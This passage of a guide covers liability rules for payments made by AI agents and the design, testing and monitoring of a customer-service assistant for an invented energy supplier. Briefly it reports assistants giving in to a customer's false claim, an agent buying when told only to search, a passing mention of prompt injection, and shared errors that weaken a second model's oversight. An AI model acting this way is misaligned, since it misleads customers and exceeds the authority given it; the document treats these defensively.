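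Colliander reports that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent falls under this exception. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that finance lawyers expect litigation over the issue. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software does not obviously qualify. A bank can argue that the agent is the customer's tool, which would make the transfer the customer's own, or that the developer is the person who received the password. Either argument would leave the customer with the loss.

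A customer's lawyer could reply that the exception suits a nephew, whom the customer knows and can judge, better than software whose behaviour even its developer can't fully predict. That is mainly an argument about what the rule should be. The lawyer may have a better chance arguing from the exception's wording that a customer who lets an agent use a browser that is already logged in hasn't handed over a password, though a court could decide that access to the browser amounts to the same thing.

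The customer has a stronger case when a thief steals the password from an agent. The customer gave the password only to the agent, and under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when someone obtains the means of access by fraud or robbery. Carelessness does not increase a customer's liability under Regulation E, so even someone who writes a PIN on a bank card keeps the protection. Citi's term on hacked tools is therefore doubtful. A prompt injection is harder to classify, because the agent itself makes the transfer, using access the customer gave it.

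The exception also explains why Wells Fargo's terms emphasise withdrawing permission. The customer must cancel the agent's access in time, keep evidence of the cancellation and show it to the bank on request. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it may not see the change. But under Regulation E, the exception ends when the customer notifies the bank, and the customer doesn't have to prove that the agent received the message. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told the agent to stop but it carried on. Regulation E would favour the customer if they had also notified the bank.

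### Card disputes and the British and European rules

A separate federal law for credit cards limits the customer's loss to $50 when someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer gets no benefit. The customer can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed.

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks have their own rules for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes a payment back from the shop's bank. The customer needs a recognised reason, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or goods that do not match the shop's description. A customer whose agent misunderstood an instruction usually has no such reason. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using an agent to giving another person your credit card, and reports that American Express is the only card provider that protects customers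 against an agent's wrong purchases.

In Britain and the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If a customer denies consenting, the bank must prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the right password is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In some cases it can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU, and it can make the customer bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with the password. A bank might argue that giving the password to an unregulated AI agent was grossly negligent. British and EU law already lets licensed companies read accounts or start payments with the customer's consent, and using an agent that works through one of them would avoid much of this argument.

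Consumers there can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, however they paid, though they may have to pay to return the goods. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so the customer depends on the shop's policy.

### The wrong shirt

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a blue shirt for less than $30, and it buys a green one for $28. The shop sends what the agent ordered. Luitel describes a different mistake, in which the user tells the agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The table gives the likely results for both, assuming the customer gave the agent access to a means of payment.

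| Rule | Told to buy a blue shirt, bought a green one | Told only to find a shirt, bought one |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, for a debit card or bank transfer | Customer bears the cost | Customer probably bears the cost |
| US credit card law | Customer probably bears the cost | Open to dispute, because the agent may have had apparent authority |
| Card chargeback | No recognised reason if the shirt matches the shop's description | The customer can claim fraud, but the shop can show that the order came from the customer's account |
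| British and EU payment law | Customer probably bears the cost, having agreed to a purchase | The bank may owe a refund, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| British and EU law on online sales | Customer can return the shirt | Customer can return the shirt |

The rules on unauthorised payments do little about the green shirt because they cover who may spend the money, and Ana wanted her agent to spend it, but on something else. The right to return goods helps more because she does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. However, it does not generally cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that spends a family's $5,000 holiday budget on nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. European travellers would have little more protection against that error than Americans.

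### What a signed mandate can prove

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The user approves this record, called a mandate, with a digital signature. The user's device makes the signature with a secret key, and other companies can check it with a matching public key. If anyone later changes even one character of the mandate, the check fails.

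AP2 allows two kinds of purchase. If Ana is present, the agent shows her a basket with the exact shirt and price, and she signs a mandate for it. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as a medium shirt for less than $30. When the agent finds a match, the shop and the payment company can check the proposed purchase against those conditions. Like ChatGPT Wallet's record of approvals, a mandate gives everyone evidence of what the user agreed to.

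This evidence would settle some disputes. If Ana signed for a basket that showed a green shirt, she could not easily claim that she had authorised only a blue one. If her mandate specified blue and the agent bought green, the record would show that the agent had exceeded its authority. The shop could have prevented that purchase by checking the colour before taking payment.

A dispute is harder to resolve if the agent left out the colour when it turned Ana's request into conditions. The green shirt would then satisfy every condition she signed. The shop and the payment company could prove that the purchase matched the mandate, but not that the mandate matched what she wanted. Ana might have noticed the omission before signing, but she might also have approved the form without reading it closely.

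Luitel suggests that the agent's developer keep the original request beside the structured version, so that an investigator can compare them. The comparison would reveal the missing word "blue" if Ana had written it, but it would not help if she had asked for "a shirt like my old one" and the agent had misjudged what she liked about it. Wagman adds that nobody can tell from a signature whether the agent acted in the user's interest. An agent whose developer was paid by shops might choose a shirt that met every condition but was worse value than another.

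AP2 also leaves open who bears the loss and how long each company must keep its records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require records that connect the user's request with the shop's order and the payment. He proposes giving each task a reference number that all the companies record, and checking the user's limits at the checkout. The check would stop an agent told only to search from buying anything, but it would not help with the green shirt if the limits did not mention the colour.

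### Who should bear the loss

Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made the party that had not adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. If Ana wrote "blue" and the agent ignored it, the developer was best placed to prevent the error, but if she never mentioned a colour, Ana was. If the shop described a green shirt as blue, the shop should pay.

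The principle gives developers a reason to improve their agents, unlike the banks' terms, which only move the loss from the bank to the customer. But working out who was at fault over one shirt may cost far more than $28. Large transfers justify a proper investigation, but for small purchases a simple refund rule like the European one is more practical, with the companies dividing the cost among themselves afterwards.

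AI agents add another party to a payment, which has complicated decades-old liability rules, according to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*. Prashant Sharma, an executive at JPMorgan Payments, expects agents that buy on their own to appear first on shops' own websites, supplied by the shops. That would make responsibility clearer, because a shop whose own agent chose the wrong shirt would have trouble blaming someone else, just as Air Canada could not avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answer.

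## Safeguards for a customer-facing assistant

A company is usually responsible for its assistant's mistakes, but it can decide in advance what the assistant may do. Suppose an energy supplier wants an assistant on its website to explain tariffs and refund overpayments. Some people who write to it will be unable to pay for heating, and a few will be in despair. The supplier, its customers and the amounts below are invented.

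### Three conversations

On 1 February 2027 Priya asks whether she would have to pay to leave her fixed tariff. Her contract runs until 31 March and has a £100 exit fee, which does not apply in the last 49 days. The model should recognise a question about exit fees, however she words it. Ordinary software then reads her contract, works out that she can leave free from 11 February, and puts the date and the fee into staff-approved wording. The model may add that waiting ten days would save her £100, but it should not count the days itself.

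Priya replies that someone at the call centre told her there was no fee. The model cannot check this and should not simply agree. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants for an invented bank. In one task, a customer claims that the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. Many models went ahead, although the bank's records had just shown that a dispute was still under review. Priya's conversation with the energy supplier goes to a member of staff, who can listen to the recording and decide whether to honour a colleague's promise.

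Tom's account is £240 in credit, and he asks for £200 back. The software has already verified his identity, but he has not sent a meter reading for months, so it will not start a refund until he does. The reading shows that he has used £65 of energy that the supplier has not yet billed:

available refund = credit − unbilled energy = £240 − £65 = £175

If the model requests £200 anyway, the software rejects the request and returns the reason, which the model explains to Tom. Once he confirms £175, the software pays it into the bank account he already uses to pay his bills. Staff must approve any new bank account or unusually large refund.

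A payment system may report that a payment timed out when it actually went through. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes this fault to test customer service assistants. A model that saw the error might try again and pay the customer twice. The software can prevent this by giving each refund a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number.

Late on Friday evening, Dana writes that her prepayment meter has run out, the baby is cold and she "can't do this any more". She may mean that she can't cope with the bills or that she is thinking of suicide, and the model should ask her which. A classifier flags the message, and the software keeps a helpline's details on the screen, stops all reminders about her debt and moves her to the front of the queue for trained staff. It also adds £15 of emergency credit under a rule that covers any customer whose meter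 is empty, so she gets heating even if the classifier fails to flag her message. A member of staff decides whether she is in danger and what to do about the debt. The model stays in the conversation until that person joins, but it must not promise to write off her debt.

| Conversation | Model | Fixed software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's exit fee | Recognises the question and explains the answer | Reads the contract, calculates the date and supplies the wording | Approves the wording and investigates the disputed promise |
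| Tom's refund | Finds out what he wants and explains a rejection | Checks identity and meter reading, sets the amount and pays once | Approves new bank details and large refunds |
| Dana's empty meter | Asks what she means and keeps talking | Adds credit, shows the helpline and alerts staff | Judges the danger and deals with the debt |

### Testing with simulated customers

Before release, the supplier can put the assistant through hundreds of such conversations without involving real customers. The best-known method is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an airline and a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The assistant gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the assistant never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one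 correct result and checks that the assistant gave the customer the necessary information.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and she wants whichever saves her more money. To pass, the assistant must record the return of the bottle, change nothing else, and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The wording of the conversation can vary.

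Tom's conversation would make a good test of this kind, with a single £175 refund as the correct result. The supplier also needs tests where the correct result is no refund. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later version of τ-bench mixes tasks where the assistant must act with tasks where it must refuse. An assistant that refused everyone would therefore fail many of the tasks.

Checking the final database can miss some errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an assistant can pass this check after returning an item without the customer's confirmation, which their policy forbids. In Dana's case, a program can check that the credit and the alert to staff went through, but someone has to read what the model wrote to her.

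Yao and colleagues enforced some rules in the software, which rejects a payment method not on the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many bags an airline passenger may check for free, appear only in the written policy. If failed tests show that the model often breaks one of the supplier's written rules, and a program could check that rule, the supplier should move it into the software.

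### When every attempt has to succeed

A supplier's assistant answers the same question for many customers, so one successful test is not enough. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an assistant succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. With eight successes in ten trials, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 80%. The estimate for four attempts is 70/210, or 33%.

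Two assistants can both succeed on 95% of single attempts but differ in pass^8, the chance that eight attempts at the same request all succeed. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If an assistant always handles 95 kinds of request out of 100 and always fails at the other five, its pass^8 is 95%.

Real assistants fall between these extremes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in 2024. If its failures were independent, its pass^8 would have been 2%, but it was about 25%. It completed some tasks every time and nearly always failed others. In the banking test, one version of GPT-5.2 succeeded 24.7% of the time on one attempt and 13.4% of the time on all four. If its failures were independent, the second figure would have been 0.4%.

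Consistent and occasional errors need different remedies. An assistant that always gets exit fees wrong will misinform every customer who asks about them, but the supplier can find the fault with one good test and correct it. An error that occurs once in 20 attempts may not appear in testing, so the supplier needs to repeat the test many times to find it and add a software check to contain it.

### Scores in 2026

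In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) retested recent models on the English tasks while preparing a Japanese version. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives newer results for banking. The table includes the 2024 scores for historical reference.

| Imaginary business | Model | Date | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-4o | June 2024 | 61% |
| Shop | GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 81% |
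| Airline | GPT-4o | June 2024 | 35% |
| Airline | GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 87% |
| Phone company | GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 85% |
| Bank | GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 26% |
| Bank | Qwen3.8 Max | Later in 2026 | 51% |

The bank is the hardest because the assistant has to find its instructions among 698 documents, and a task needs about 19 of them on average. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed, the best model in March succeeded only 39.7% of the time, so better retrieval alone would not have been enough. An energy supplier with a few tariffs and a short refund policy is closer to the shop, but adding years of old price lists would make it more like the bank.

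Flaws in the test cause some of the recorded failures. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid, for example because the customer had several payment cards and nothing indicated which one to use. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95% of the valid airline tasks but 28% of the invalid ones. The original scoring also left out conversations in which a model repeatedly gave an empty reply, which raised the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 28.7% to 93.3%. A supplier should have a person complete each test task to confirm that it is possible, and should count repeated empty replies as failures.

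Telephone calls are harder still. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from the company behind τ-bench, reports that voice assistants completed 26% to 38% of tasks in realistic calls with noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text assistants that reason before replying. Many failed because they misheard a name or an email address and then could not verify the caller. Good results on the supplier's website would not justify putting the same assistant on its phone line.

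### Simulated and real customers

Customers simulated by a language model are easier for an assistant to serve than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave their details at once and rarely lost their temper. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

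People also disagreed with the automatic grades. They judged a third of the passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failing ones successful. In some of these cases, the people may have been wrong. For example, a customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids will probably be satisfied, but the database check rightly records a failure.

The results also depend on who the customer is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant running on GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. In simulations, changing the model that played the customer moved the score by up to nine points, almost as much as replacing the assistant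 might. The gap between speakers may be smaller with models newer than GPT-4o, but a supplier cannot find out by testing with simulated customers who all write alike.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The supplier's human testers should include people who write in short fragments, speak English as a second language or are angry about a bill.

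### When two safeguards fail together

The failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the model requests the wrong amount in 200 of 10,000 refund conversations, and the software's check against the account catches 95% of these errors, so ten wrong refunds get through. If the model and the check both rely on a meter reading that is wrong, both will miss the error, and the 95% catch rate won't apply.

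Many companies use a second language model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If the assistant's model accepts 10% of false statements about tariffs and the checker accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when r is 0. That share rises to 5% if the assistant's model accepts every false statement that the checker accepts.

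Buying the checker from a different company may give only limited protection against shared errors. In one of their measurements, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the tariff example, this difference would reduce the joint error from about 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the rate if the two models erred independently. Across the 15 models they tested, pairing models from different families had little consistent effect on how often both accepted a false statement, and the accuracy of each model mattered more.

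A more capable model is not necessarily a more independent checker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

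A check is more useful if it uses different information from the assistant. The refund software reads Tom's account, not the conversation, so a persuasive customer cannot influence it. A second model that reads the same outdated tariff page as the first will probably approve the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that can be run without knowing the correct answers. The supplier asks the checker separately whether "Priya must pay a fee today" and "Priya can leave free today" are true. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test cannot catch a checker that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

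Tests can miss errors when they rest on the same misunderstandings as the system. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues had AI systems build complete customer service assistants from a business's handbooks, emails and call recordings. Only a simulated client, whom the builders could question, knew some of the rules. The best AI builder's assistants passed 23.9% of the final tests, compared with 82.2% for assistants built by human experts. The AI builders asked the client almost nothing and then wrote tests based on their own misunderstandings. At the energy supplier, the people who handle refunds every day should write some of the tests, rather than leaving them all to whoever wrote the system prompt.

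### Handing over to a person

An assistant's confidence is an unreliable guide to when it should call for help. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success better than older models' did. But if an assistant succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its ratings match its average success without helping the supplier tell which conversations to pass on. Recent models were generally better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on a test of more open-ended tasks.

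Fixed rules should therefore trigger most handovers. A customer should reach a person after asking for one, after two failed identity checks, or after disputing what the records show. The limit on repeated attempts matters because assistants often fail to detect that they are stuck. Sierra describes calls in which background noise drowns out a customer's "yes" and the assistant asks again and again. Tests with simulated customers will probably underestimate how many handovers the supplier needs, because real customers lose patience sooner.

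τ-bench grades an assistant when its conversation ends, so its scores reveal little about what happens to a customer whom it passes to staff. The handover can fail because nobody is available. If the supplier has no trained staff on Friday night, the software must tell Dana so and connect her directly to a service that is open. A promise that someone will call on Monday could leave her waiting for help that she needs now.

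A handover also fails if the customer has to start again. The staff member needs to see the customer's recent messages, which identity checks succeeded, what the assistant has already done and promised, and why it handed over the conversation. A summary saves time but may repeat any mistake the model made about what the customer meant, so Dana's own words should appear above the summary. The staff member also needs the authority to act, because just reading Priya the same exit-fee rule again would add nothing to the assistant's answer.

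The supplier can measure how long customers wait, how many give up in the queue and how many write again about the same problem within a week. A low number of handovers doesn't by itself show success, because an assistant that hides the way to reach a person will also have few handovers.

### What strict limits cost

Deployers object that an assistant with too many limits is useless. If every refund needs approval, the customer waits and the supplier pays for both the assistant and the staff. The average cost of a conversation is roughly

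cost = m + (1 − a) × s

where m is the cost of running the model, a is the share of conversations that the assistant completes alone, and s is the cost of a staff member's time. Suppose m is 10p and s is £5. An assistant that completes 80% alone costs £1.10 per conversation. If stricter limits reduce this to 65%, the cost rises to £1.85. The extra 75p is worth paying if the limits prevent one £75 mistake in every 100 conversations, but not if they prevent one in every 1,000.

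The calculation supports the deployers on small, reversible matters. For example, the supplier could let the assistant refund £20 without a person's approval and accept some errors. The calculation supports them less on payments to new bank accounts, where a single fraud may cost thousands. How quickly Dana reaches a person should not depend on such a calculation.

Limits also differ in how many legitimate requests they block. The £175 limit on Tom's refund stops only wrong refunds if his records are right, whereas a rule that sends every refund to staff mostly delays correct ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested on τ-bench, so a precise check on amounts should prevent many errors while blocking few legitimate requests.

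A better model can also complete more conversations, but price and speed limit this option too. In the banking test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same success rate, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long. A customer may give up before a slow assistant finishes, but the test would still count the task as completed.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable a system needs to be should depend on how much it does alone. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time could be useful to a call centre worker who checks its drafts, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds unsupervised. The supplier could start by having the assistant only write drafts, then let it act alone on one kind of request at a time, once its reliability on that kind has passed a threshold set in advance.

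### After release

Staff should keep reading conversations, some chosen at random and some because they involved a refund, a complaint or a handover. Random samples can miss rare events. If reviewers read 300 conversations and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one customer in 1,000 is in distress, a sample of that size will probably include none. Reviewers therefore need to search for conversations with distressed customers, including ones the classifier did not flag, such as those where a customer with an empty meter stopped replying.

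The supplier should test the assistant again after any change to the model, the system prompt, the documents or the payment software, as the failure of Tessa showed. Rabanser and colleagues tested models by rewording requests, renaming database fields and deliberately making tools fail. The models handled most technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when requests were reworded. The supplier should also repeat its tests on a schedule, because a tariff can expire even when nobody has changed the assistant.

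Staff should record every failure, including errors that the software blocked, along with the versions of the model, prompt and documents in use. A rise in rejected refund requests is an early warning that the model has become worse, even though no customer has lost money. If an outside company runs the assistant, the contract should require it to report such errors to the supplier.

Correcting the page that caused an error does not help customers who have already received the wrong answer. Suppose the assistant told people for nine days that the exit fee applied until the last day of the contract. If the logs record which version of the rule each reply used, the supplier can find everyone who was misinformed, including those who worded the question unusually. It should write to all of them and refund anyone who paid a fee because of the answer. Air Canada refused Jake Moffatt a refund over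 its chatbot's wrong answer and lost at a tribunal.

Finally, the supplier needs a way to switch the assistant off, with separate controls for refunds, tariff answers and the whole service, so that a fault in refunds doesn't stop Priya from checking her contract. When the assistant is off, customers should still see a phone number, the helpline details and a form for reporting an empty meter, and the emergency credit should still work. The supplier also needs a rule for refunds already in progress, such as holding them until a person has checked each one. Someone with permission to use the switch must be on duty whenever the assistant is running, and the supplier should practise switching it off on a quiet morning to find out whether the phone lines can take the extra calls.
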